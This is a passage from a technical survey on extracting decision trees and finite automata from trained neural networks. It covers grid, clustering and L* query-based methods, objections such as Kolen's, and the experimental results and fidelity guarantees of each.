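The contradiction proves the rule for every x between 0 and 1, which no number of queries could do. For larger networks, Thrun finds the ranges with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values that linear constraints allow. The same method can check M-of-N rules, or rules about when one output exceeds all the others. It applies to any network whose activation functions are continuous and monotonic.

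But failing to reach a contradiction proves nothing. The method treats the hidden units in a layer as independent, so it can miss a contradiction that depends on how their values vary together. It also only checks rules, so a separate search has to propose them. With yes-or-no features, Thrun searches from general rules to more specific ones. With numerical features, he starts from a training example and gradually widens each feature's range as long as the proof succeeds. Craven, whose own method competes with Thrun's, objects that this often yields rules that are too specific, and that it becomes increasingly hard to find the regions that no rule covers yet. A tree gives an answer for every input from the start, though some of its answers may differ from the network's.

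### Same answers, different workings

If two networks give the same answer to every input but compute it differently, TREPAN builds the same tree for both, given the same training data and random draws. The tree therefore cannot be evidence that a network uses one computation rather than the other.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks that differ internally. One has four noisy units with feedback between them, and the other passes signals only forward along a chain. When the output is due, both have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

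Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an even or odd number of 1s, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the values of some hidden units from one sequence's run into another's to see which units carried the answer. In ten networks, two units were enough to control the output more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks required three units, and one required four.

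Some uses of an extracted tree don't require knowing how the network reached its decisions. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) describes a network that decides which information to collect from a study participant next, and a method that turns the network into one shallow tree per measurement period. The trees replace the network, and researchers can apply them by hand, audit them, amend them and include them in a written protocol.

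The objection matters when the network stays in use and people rely on the tree to explain it. If postcode and income nearly always go together in the data, a tree could test income while the network relied on postcode, and the two would still agree on almost every case. An auditor checking for discrimination by postcode would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a partial remedy, which is to compare which features matter most to each model, or which changes to an input would alter each model's answer. Comparing outputs can't replace this check. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that models can match in their predictions even when different parts of the input drive them.

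An even stricter test intervenes inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes simple rules for how transformers classify rows of a table. A rule passes only if its outputs closely match the model's and it still holds under an intervention that keeps only the components it names. The rules passed on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2. TREPAN's trees can't be tested this way as they stand, because they don't refer to any component of the network.

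### Trees and modern networks

Recent tests suggest that small trees describe deeper networks poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted trees to networks' outputs near individual inputs, which should be easier than describing a whole network. Fidelity levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three hidden layers. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate a curved boundary with a staircase. Craven had already warned that slanted boundaries could make a complete tree too large to understand. Trees with gradual splits matched the networks better, but an input does not follow a single path through them.

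Using many trees also helps. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, to the essay scores given by a transformer called DeBERTa. The forest took measured features of the essays as input and explained between 81% and 95% of the variance in the scores. However, a forest is much harder to read than a single tree.

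In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) started with known decision trees and trained language models on them. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model learned a random tree that used one to four of the fields. GPT-5.1, a stronger language model, then wrote a rule from ten of a fine-tuned model's decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cases.

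When the fine-tuned models gave no explanation or a misleading one, measuring how sensitive each decision was to each field improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Several other methods of examining the models' internals did not reliably help. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them for reasons worked at least as well as any internal method. Ten decisions are far fewer than the thousands TREPAN collects at each node, so the experiment shows how much internal access can add when queries are scarce, not how well TREPAN would do. Each model learned its decisions from an explicit decision tree, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models contain such trees.

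## Finite automata from the hidden states of recurrent networks

To extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network, a researcher has to decide which hidden vectors count as the same state. Around 1990 several groups noticed that the hidden vectors of trained networks form clusters, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) based an extraction method on these clusters in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Omlin and Giles (1996) later measured how good the resulting automata were in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated their own method, also on second-order networks, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

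### Dividing the hidden space into boxes

Both groups used second-order networks, in which the weights apply to products of a hidden unit and an input unit. If S_j(t) is the value of hidden unit j at step t, and I_k(t) is 1 when the current symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise, the update is

S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j,k W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t) ),

where g is the logistic function. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own table of weights for turning the old hidden vector into the new one. One hidden unit doubles as the output, and the network accepts a string if that unit is above 0.5 at the end.

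Two hidden units are enough for the task of accepting strings with an even number of 1s. Call them E and O, start them at (1, 0), and let E be the output. When the symbol is 0, the new values are

E′ = g(6E − 6O) and O′ = g(6O − 6E).

When the symbol is 1, the two formulas swap. From the initial state, reading a 0 leads to about (0.998, 0.002) and reading a 1 leads to about (0.002, 0.998).

The extraction works as follows:

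1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden vectors into boxes.
2. Make the box that contains the initial hidden vector the start state.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from that vector and see which box the new vector falls in. A box reached for the first time becomes a new state. If the search has visited the box before, only the transition is new.
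4. Do the same for each new state in the order of discovery (a breadth-first search), always continuing from the vector that first reached the box. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5 there.
6. Minimise the automaton with a standard algorithm, which merges states that no further input could tell apart. The accepted strings stay the same.

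With q = 2, the even-number network has four boxes. The search reaches two of them, (high, low) and (low, high), and finds the Even and Odd states with the correct arrows.

N hidden units give q^N boxes. Three units give 8 boxes with q = 2 and 1,000 with q = 10, but a hundred units give about 1.3 × 10^30 even with q = 2. The search stays feasible only because it creates states just for the boxes the network enters. In a two-unit example from Omlin and Giles, the network enters six of the nine boxes.

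Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network. A box that is too large can cover two states that need to stay apart, while boxes that are too small may make the automaton follow accidental details of the hidden vectors. Omlin and Giles try increasing values of q, starting at 2, and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. In their experiments, this automaton also had the fewest states. Their test uses the correct labels rather than the network's outputs, so it selects for accuracy and not directly for fidelity.

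### Experiments on small languages

The usual test cases were the Tomita grammars, seven languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982:

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
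| 6 | numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 |

In a companion conference paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata from a four-unit network while it was learning grammar 4. The number of states started small, rose and then fell. Once the network had learned the grammar, the minimised automaton had four states whatever the value of q.

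They also tried a language they did not know. A program generated a random automaton with ten states and used it to label 1,000 training strings. Three of four networks learned these strings. The researchers extracted the same ten-state automaton from two of them, one with ten hidden units and one with six. They guessed that it was the automaton the program had generated, and a check confirmed this. The networks misclassified a small share of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, while the extracted automaton classifies strings of any length correctly.

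Omlin and Giles repeated the comparison on a larger scale, again with a random ten-state automaton instead of a Tomita grammar. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets and extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. These are some of the average error rates:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
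|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest consistent automaton, meaning the smallest one that was correct on all the training strings, did far better than the network on long strings if the network had learned the language reasonably well. With only 50 training strings, none of the automata extracted from the network performed well.

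By the same figures, the automaton and the network disagree on about 4.6% of the strings in the second row, so the automaton's fidelity there is only about 95%. It reproduces almost none of the network's mistakes on strings of 1,000 symbols.

### Why an automaton can do better than its network

Small deviations in a network's hidden vector can build up from one symbol to the next. This cannot happen in an automaton, because it is in exactly one of its states after each symbol.

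In the even-number network, for example, the gap between the two units changes in size from d to tanh(3d) at every step, where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. The gap settles at about 0.995, so the network can remember indefinitely whether the count is even. With weights of 1.8 instead of 6, the gap changes from d to tanh(0.9d), which is always smaller than d. It shrinks from 1 to 0.18 after ten symbols and to about 0.00001 after a hundred, when even a very small imbalance in the weights can determine the answer.

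Extraction with q = 2 still finds the perfect two-state automaton. The first 0 leads to (0.86, 0.14), which is in the same box as the start, and the first 1 leads to (0.14, 0.86), in the opposite box. The next step from there leads back to boxes already visited, so the search stops before the network has run long enough to forget. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise note that a correct automaton can come from a network that handles long strings badly, and they study how regions that first act as states degrade when the same symbol arrives repeatedly.

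Omlin and Giles attribute their networks' errors to this kind of instability. However, the networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.61% of 100-symbol strings and 4.59% of 1,000-symbol strings, so most of the errors must arise within the first 100 symbols.

### Kolen's objection

A method that ignores a network's long-run behavior can also find an automaton where none exists. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen pointed out that in automata theory, two situations are the same state only if every possible continuation produces the same outputs from both. The grid instead groups situations whose current hidden vectors are close together.

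One of Kolen's examples is the rule that doubles a number x and drops the whole-number part. An observer writes A when x is below one half and B otherwise. Starting from 0.3000 and 0.3001, the rule produces the same letters for ten steps. At the eleventh step the two values are 0.40 and 0.60, and the letters differ. Any box that contains both starting points therefore groups two states that lead to different outputs.

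Recurrent networks can also amplify small differences between starting states. Kolen built one with three hidden units and ran it from 1,000 starting vectors, all within 0.01 of a common point. After ten steps every copy still gave the same output. By the seventeenth step some gave A and others gave B, and after 50 steps the vectors had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Dividing the state space into smaller boxes would only delay the split. To an observer, the network would seem to jump at random from one state to several others, although it is deterministic.

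Kolen also argued that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. For example, an observer might watch a dot on a spinning wheel and note at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. Wheels of all speeds together produce a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because recognizing it requires counting the r's. With three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language from a more complex class.

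The wheel example is a weaker argument against extraction than the network with spreading states. Training fixes which outputs mean "accept" and "reject", so the observer doesn't choose that part of the division. Also, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences. Kolen accepts that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants a finite automaton and will discard the network.

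### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that Kolen's objection does not apply to networks that robustly carry out a finite automaton's computation. Robustly means that the network still computes correctly when small errors, such as rounding errors, disturb its hidden state. The hidden space of such a network must mirror the structure of the smallest automaton for the task.

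*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online textbook, spells out what this means. Each state s of the automaton has its own region X_s of hidden vectors. The regions are closed (they include their boundaries), do not overlap, and have some volume. If f_a is the network's update on symbol a, and δ is the automaton's transition function, then

f_a(X_s) ⊆ X_δ(s,a)

for every state and symbol. Vectors in one region may still drift apart, but they all arrive in the same next region, so the automaton never has to split a state.

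It follows that a fine enough grid will work. A finite number of non-overlapping closed regions in a bounded space must have a smallest gap, d, between them. A box with sides of 1/q has a diagonal of √N/q, so if q is larger than √N/d, no box can touch two regions. Each box then belongs to a single state, every transition the search records is correct, and minimisation merges the boxes that cover the same state. For two units and a gap of 0.5, q = 3 is enough. For a hundred units and the same gap, this bound requires q = 21. In practice nobody knows d beforehand, so a researcher can't tell from the theorem whether a given grid is fine enough.

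The theorem also does not help to decide whether a particular trained network is robust. The even-number networks with weights of 6 and 1.8 both give correct answers on short strings, but only the first is robust. Nor does the theorem help with a network whose language is not regular, meaning that no finite automaton can recognize that language.

Noise limits how many such networks there can be. Maass and Orponen (1996) showed in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces networks with continuous values to the power of finite automata. Casey had drawn a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, and corrected an error in the proof in *Correction to Proof* (1998). But Maass and Sontag proved in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that under Gaussian noise, which is occasionally very large,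 networks cannot recognize many regular languages. On the even-number task, for instance, each symbol would bring some chance of a jump into the wrong region, and those chances add up over a long string.

### Networks that learn something other than an automaton

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, looked for the uncovered cases in practice. They trained networks with only two hidden units on Tomita's original, small sets of example strings, and replaced the fixed boxes with a division that follows Kolen's definition of a state. The procedure begins with two regions, the hidden vectors that the network accepts and those that it rejects. It splits a region whenever the same symbol sends different parts of that region to different regions. If the splitting stops, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly, but it never stops if the network's language is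 not regular.

A computer can only approximate this, so Blair and Pollack ran the procedure on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. A similar number of states on both grids suggests that the language is regular, while rapid growth suggests that it is not. For grammar 1 they found two states both times. For grammars 2, 3 and 7 the count rose from a few hundred to more than 800, and these networks still recognized non-regular languages after 10,000 passes through the training data. All of them classified their training strings correctly. Blair and Pollack conclude that a network this small can fit sparse examples more easily with a non-regular language.

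The network for grammar 4 switched from one kind of behaviour to the other in a single pass. After 371 passes it had learned its training strings, and the finer grid produced automata with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, when the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004, the procedure stopped at the correct four-state automaton. The network for grammar 5 was also regular, but its hidden vectors looked scattered, with no clusters, and its automaton had seven states instead of four. Visible clusters are therefore not a reliable sign of an automaton, and a network that is correct on its training data may have learned a language other than the intended one.

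This analysis becomes impractical as the number of hidden units grows, and Blair and Pollack do not claim that it is efficient in higher dimensions.

### Other ways to group hidden vectors

Henrik Jacobsson reviewed this field in 2005, in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, and found that most methods divided the hidden space into regions, ran the network to see which regions it visited, built a machine from the transitions, and minimised it. The methods differed most in how they divided the space. Jacobsson soon developed an algorithm that splits and merges regions according to the outputs that follow from them, much as Kolen's definition requires. It extracted machines from networks with about 1,000 hidden units.

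K-means clustering is a common replacement for the grid. The user chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm alternates between assigning each hidden vector to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its group. The number of groups no longer depends on the number of hidden units. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied k-means to second-order networks on all seven Tomita grammars. The results were stable, and some of the automata were again more accurate than the networks they came from.

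The same group compared several types of recurrent network in 2018. Most did well on the easier grammars, but extraction was less successful on harder ones, and only some types of network gave good automata on the hardest. Grammars 5 and 6 are the hardest of the seven because changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable. Their smallest automata have only four and three states respectively, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a language is to extract.

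Training can also make the clusters tighter. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function during training. This pushed the hidden units towards their extreme values, where noise has less effect, and the hidden vectors formed clusters resembling the states of an automaton.

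In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis build an automaton by merging states rather than dividing the whole space. They start with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of the strings in a sample, then merge states whose hidden vectors are similar. On all seven Tomita grammars, they obtained automata that matched the networks. Using more sample strings helped, as did continuing to train after the network had learned the language perfectly. The extra training compressed the hidden vectors into fewer distinct places.

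### How states merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, explain how such compression can turn a network into an automaton. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to report, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. The training data contained all sequences of up to ten symbols. The network went on to give correct answers on sequences of 10,000 symbols, although nothing in its training had penalised errors beyond the tenth.

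They extracted an automaton after every pass through the data, treating two hidden vectors as the same state only if they were almost identical. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged that every transition led back to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error dropped at all sequence lengths at once. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in the number of states on grammar 4 more than thirty years earlier.

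Two hidden vectors in a 100-dimensional space would almost never coincide by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the continuity of the network. Suppose that two sequences require the same answer and have nearby hidden vectors, but the network gives that answer for only one of them. Moving the vector with the wrong output towards the one with the right output also moves its output towards the right answer, so bringing the vectors together can be the quickest way to reduce the error.

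To make this precise, they model just the two vectors and treat the rest of the network as a smooth function that training can adjust freely. The squared distance between the vectors then ends up at

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the correct answers for the two sequences differ, now or after any continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data and with how sharply the network's outputs change between the two vectors. If the correct answers ever differ, B and the final distance are both above zero. If they always agree, B is zero, and the vectors merge completely when A is negative.

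For pairs that always agree, the condition comes down to

C < N × G^(n−m).

C is a constant that depends on the network, and N is the number of continuations in the training data. At each step, the untrained network multiplies distances by G, which is below 1. The shorter of the two sequences has m symbols, and the shortest continuation has n. Merging therefore requires enough data, small enough starting weights and long enough sequences. With G = 0.8 and n = 0, the factor G^(n−m) is about 3 when m = 5 and about 9 when m = 10.

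The experiments agreed with these predictions. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged required the same answers after every continuation. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that kept their tree and performed at chance level on sequences of 100 symbols and networks that were always right.

Short sequences often fail to merge, so the final automaton has many more states than it needs. Minimising it leaves two states, Even and Odd. The minimisation step is worth keeping because counting clusters in this network would overestimate the complexity of what it had learned.

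The model leaves out much of what happens in training, including any interaction among more than two vectors, and doesn't by itself explain why the tree appears first. In a second version, two vectors that move at different speeds can separate before they merge, which may explain the order. Networks trained on randomly generated automata behaved much like the one trained on even and odd counts. A transformer trained on subtraction behaved differently, with clear merging in its attention patterns but not in its hidden vectors.

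### From automata to transducers

A finite automaton only accepts or rejects a string, while a finite-state transducer also writes output as it reads. It can therefore turn one string into another, such as "run" with the tags for third person, singular and present into "runs". Phone keyboards and other devices with little computing power still use transducers, but an expert needs about forty hours to build one by hand for a single language's basic inflections. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) extracts transducers from the hidden states of recurrent networks.

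They first align each input string with its output, so that each input symbol has a piece of output, possibly empty. They then train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output from the hidden state and the next input symbol. An extra penalty keeps the weights from magnifying small differences between hidden states, the effect Kolen warned about. They avoid recurrent networks with gates and memory cells, partly because automata were harder to extract from them in the 2018 comparison.

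After training, the algorithm runs the network on the training strings and on artificial ones, and groups the hidden vectors with k-means. Sometimes the same input symbol leads from vectors in one group to different groups, or produces different outputs. If both outcomes are common, a simple classifier splits the group in two. If one is rare, the algorithm deletes it. Finally, the algorithm minimises the automaton, as methods from the 1990s did.

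On word inflection, the extracted transducers beat two standard algorithms that learn transducers directly from examples in 21 of the 22 languages in the results table, often by a wide margin. For Cebuano and Tajik, they were as accurate as transducers that linguistics students had written by hand, with 86.5% and 93.8% of test words correct. For Tagalog, they got 38% correct, compared with 78% for the handwritten transducer. Extracted transducers can also be much larger than handwritten ones. The extracted Cebuano transducer has 280 states, compared with 30 for the handwritten one.

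Results were weaker on converting spelling to pronunciation, where accuracy ranged from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. The method still beat the standard algorithms in all 15 languages. One cause of the low accuracy is that the network reads from left to right. The c in "cat" sounds like a k and the c in "cent" like an s, but the network must assign the sound before it reads the next letter. On modernising historical spellings, the method came first in four of seven languages.

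Ginn and colleagues judge the transducers by accuracy and use the network only as a step towards them. Kolen had no objection to extraction for this purpose. The data are noisy sets of real words, a considerable advance on languages with ten states or fewer, but the networks are still small and have a single recurrent layer.

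## Automata learned by asking the network questions

Methods that divide the hidden space into boxes or clusters choose the division before knowing whether it separates the right states. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, finds the states of an unknown automaton by testing strings, without needing hidden vectors. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used it in 2018 to extract automata from recurrent networks, and expanded the work in the journal version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2022).

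### How L* works

L* sends two kinds of query to a source of answers, which Angluin called the teacher. In a membership query, L* submits a string, and the teacher replies whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits a proposed automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it accepts exactly the strings in the language or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

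The answers go into an observation table. Each row stands for a string and each column for a continuation, and a cell holds 1 if the string followed by the continuation is in the language. The upper rows are candidates for states. The lower rows extend each upper string by one symbol, so they show where the transitions lead. Before L* can build an automaton, the table must meet two conditions:

- It must be closed, meaning that every lower row matches some upper row. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that is not in the table yet. L* moves that row to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
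- It must be consistent, meaning that if two upper rows match, their extensions by the same symbol match too. If they don't, the two strings belong to different states, and L* adds a column that tells them apart.

For the language of strings with an even number of 1s, L* starts with the empty string in the upper part, 0 and 1 in the lower part, and a single column for the empty continuation. The empty string and 0 are in the language and 1 is not. No upper row matches the row for 1, so L* moves it up and adds 10 and 11:

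| String | Part of table | In the language? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | 1 |
| 1 | upper | 0 |
| 0 | lower | 1 |
| 10 | lower | 0 |
| 11 | lower | 1 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because no two upper rows match. The two upper rows become the states Even and Odd. The row for 0 matches the empty string's row, so reading a 0 in Even leads back to Even. The row for 11 also matches it, so reading a 1 in Odd leads to Even. After five membership queries, L* proposes the correct automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

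Other languages take more than one proposal. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through one that is the second Tomita grammar, repetitions of 10, with different letters. The same opening steps give an automaton with two states, which wrongly accepts 00. When the teacher returns 00, L* adds 0 and 00 to the upper rows. The rows for 1 and 0 match, but 10 is in the language and 00 is not, so the table is inconsistent. L* adds a column for the continuation 0, and the upper rows become:

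| String | Nothing added | 0 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 |

The three different rows are the three states of the correct automaton.

L* therefore separates two strings only when some continuation leads to different answers. Kolen accused the grid methods of ignoring this definition of a state. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that L* ends with the unique smallest automaton if the language is regular and the teacher answers correctly. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample.

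### Comparing a network with an automaton

A trained network can easily serve as the teacher for membership queries, since running it on a string gives the answer. Equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many strings to check, and the network has no list of states to compare with the automaton's.

Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough, finite picture of the network, and they refine the picture only where it causes trouble:

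1. Treat the whole hidden space as one region.
2. Run Omlin and Giles's breadth-first search on the network, and follow each string through the proposed automaton at the same time.
3. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings reach the same region but different states of the automaton, find a continuation that those two states classify differently. One must exist, because L* proposes only automata without redundant states. Add the continuation to both strings and run the network on them. If the network contradicts the automaton on either one, return it as a counterexample. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the region is too coarse, so split it and search again.
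5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the automaton.

Suppose L* has proposed the Even–Odd automaton for the two-unit network described earlier. The empty string and the string 1 both reach the only region, but the automaton puts them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, just as the automaton does, so the region is too coarse. Splitting it separates the hidden vector (1, 0) from (0.002, 0.998), and the next search ends without a conflict.

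Each split adds one region. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest margin it can, draws the boundary between the new hidden vector and the earlier ones. The number of regions therefore depends on how many conflicts occur, not on how many hidden units the network has.

Because the method starts with one region, it may accept a wrong automaton before any conflict appears. Two precautions reduce this risk. The first split cuts the space along the ten hidden dimensions that differ most, giving up to 1,024 regions, and the method tests a few extra strings before it accepts an automaton. When Weiss and colleagues removed both precautions, most of the extracted automata had about two states, and fidelity on random automata fell to between 54% and 75%.

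Even with the precautions, an accepted automaton may differ from the network. The search follows only one hidden vector out of each region, and other vectors in the region may behave differently. The final automaton agrees with the rough picture of the network, but Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee about the network itself to future work.

### Speed and size

The experiments used two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both have gates that control what the hidden state keeps and discards. For each Tomita grammar, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 hidden units until it reached 100% accuracy on its test set. Their method then extracted the correct automaton from each network in under a second.

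They also generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and three or five symbols, and trained six two-layer networks on each, with hidden states of 50, 100 or 500 numbers. They limited extraction to 30 seconds. Whenever all the networks of a given type and size had perfect test scores, the extracted automata agreed with them on every test string, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The table compares the method with a grid that cuts each hidden dimension in two and with k-means clustering. Each row averages results from ten networks trained on languages with three symbols.

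| Networks | Method | Time | States | Fidelity, 100-symbol strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size 50, 5-state target | L* with refinement | 7 s | 11 | 100% |
| | Grid | 100 s | 16,868 | 100% |
| | K-means | 49 s | 4.5 | 85% |
| LSTM, size 500, 10-state target | L* with refinement | 16 s | 10 | 100% |
| | Grid | 503 s | 64,720 | no string covered |
| | K-means | 251 s | 12 | 89% |
| GRU, size 500, 10-state target | L* with refinement | 12 s | 10 | 100% |
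| | Grid | 502 s | 82,378 | no string covered |
| | K-means | 93 s | 10 | 99% |

On the larger networks, the grid method reached the 500-second limit with so many transitions missing that no 100-symbol string had a complete path. K-means did nearly as well as L* on the GRUs but much worse on the LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Extraction is much harder when the network has not learned its language well. On random automata with ten states and ten symbols, the smaller networks reached only 74% to 79% accuracy, and extraction did not finish. For LSTMs with a hidden state of 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the automaton from 116 states to 810, but fidelity on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%. The comparisons took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Most of the time went into filling L*'s table, because L* cannot tolerate noise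 and adds states to match every quirk of the network.

When time runs out, the method returns L*'s latest proposal. The automaton built from the regions, which it could return instead, matched the network on only 61% to 70% of strings in these tests. A likely reason is that L* checks every state against a growing list of continuations, while the regions reflect only the immediate answer and the next step.

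### Mistakes in networks with perfect scores

Testing random strings and stopping at the first disagreement is a much cruder way to answer equivalence queries, but it also works on simple languages. It was enough for all seven Tomita grammars and took about ten seconds for each.

Balanced brackets show the weakness of searching for counterexamples at random. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize strings with balanced brackets, in which any of the 26 letters may also appear. No finite automaton can recognize these strings at every nesting depth, but L* can propose automata that are correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increases that depth. There are 28^4 = 614,656 four-symbol strings, and only (()) has nested, balanced brackets, so a random search is unlikely to find it.

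In 400 seconds, random testing found two counterexamples for the GRU and three for the LSTM, one of which took 231 seconds. It reached only depth 2 on the GRU and depth 3 on the LSTM. The refinement method reached depth 8 on both. Most of its counterexamples came within ten seconds and contained only brackets. Its final automata matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87% and 94% for random testing.

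The GRU classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet it accepted a string with unbalanced brackets, one of the last strings the extraction method found. The extracted automaton resembled a bracket counter at first and then became irregular, which suggests that the network had picked up peculiarities of the few deeply nested training examples.

The errors were clearer for an LSTM trained to recognize simple e-mail addresses, which consist of a name starting with a letter, then an @ sign, more letters or digits, and an ending such as .com or .net. The LSTM scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the refinement method found that it accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @ sign. The method found each one in less than four seconds, while random testing found no such error in 400 seconds.

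However, the method did not produce a usable description of the e-mail network. After three minutes, L* had built an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Here, extraction helped find errors that the perfect test score had not revealed.

### What a sampling guarantee covers

Random testing has an advantage that refinement lacks, because statistics can say how much a passed test is worth. It is also fully query-based. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, built an extraction method on it, using a version of L* that Angluin had already proposed. The user chooses a tolerated share of disagreement, ε, and a tolerated risk of failure, δ. At the i-th equivalence query, the method draws

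r = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

random strings, rounded up, and accepts the automaton only if it agrees with the network on all of them. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first query takes 74 strings and the tenth takes 199.

If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings, the chance that r random strings all miss the disagreement is below (1 − ε)^r, which is less than e^(−εr). The formula for r makes this at most δ/2^i for the i-th automaton L* proposes. The bounds δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on add up to at most δ, so however many automata L* proposes, the risk that the method accepts one with fidelity below 1 − ε is at most δ.

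That fidelity applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the test strings. If the distribution hardly ever produces nested brackets, an automaton that gets all of them wrong can pass. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the network, not with the language the network was trained to recognize. In one of Mayr's experiments, the network misclassified 43% of its test strings. Yet twenty extractions, each stopped at a limit on the number of states, gave six different automata with 11 to 13 states, all of which disagreed with the network on less than 5% of strings. A second network, trained on other examples of the same language, gave eleven automata with 4 to 27 states, all of which disagreed with that network on more than 5% of strings.

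Those runs ended at a limit because L* may never finish on a network whose language is not regular. Mayr therefore caps the number of states or the length of the queries. An automaton returned at the cap has failed its last test, so the original guarantee no longer applies. If it disagreed with the network on k of r strings, Mayr replaces ε with

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ)/(r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With three disagreements in 199 strings and δ at 5%, ε* is 8.7%. This figure describes one particular run. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a bound that holds for any automaton the procedure might return, and by their formula three disagreements would give about 21% at the same settings.

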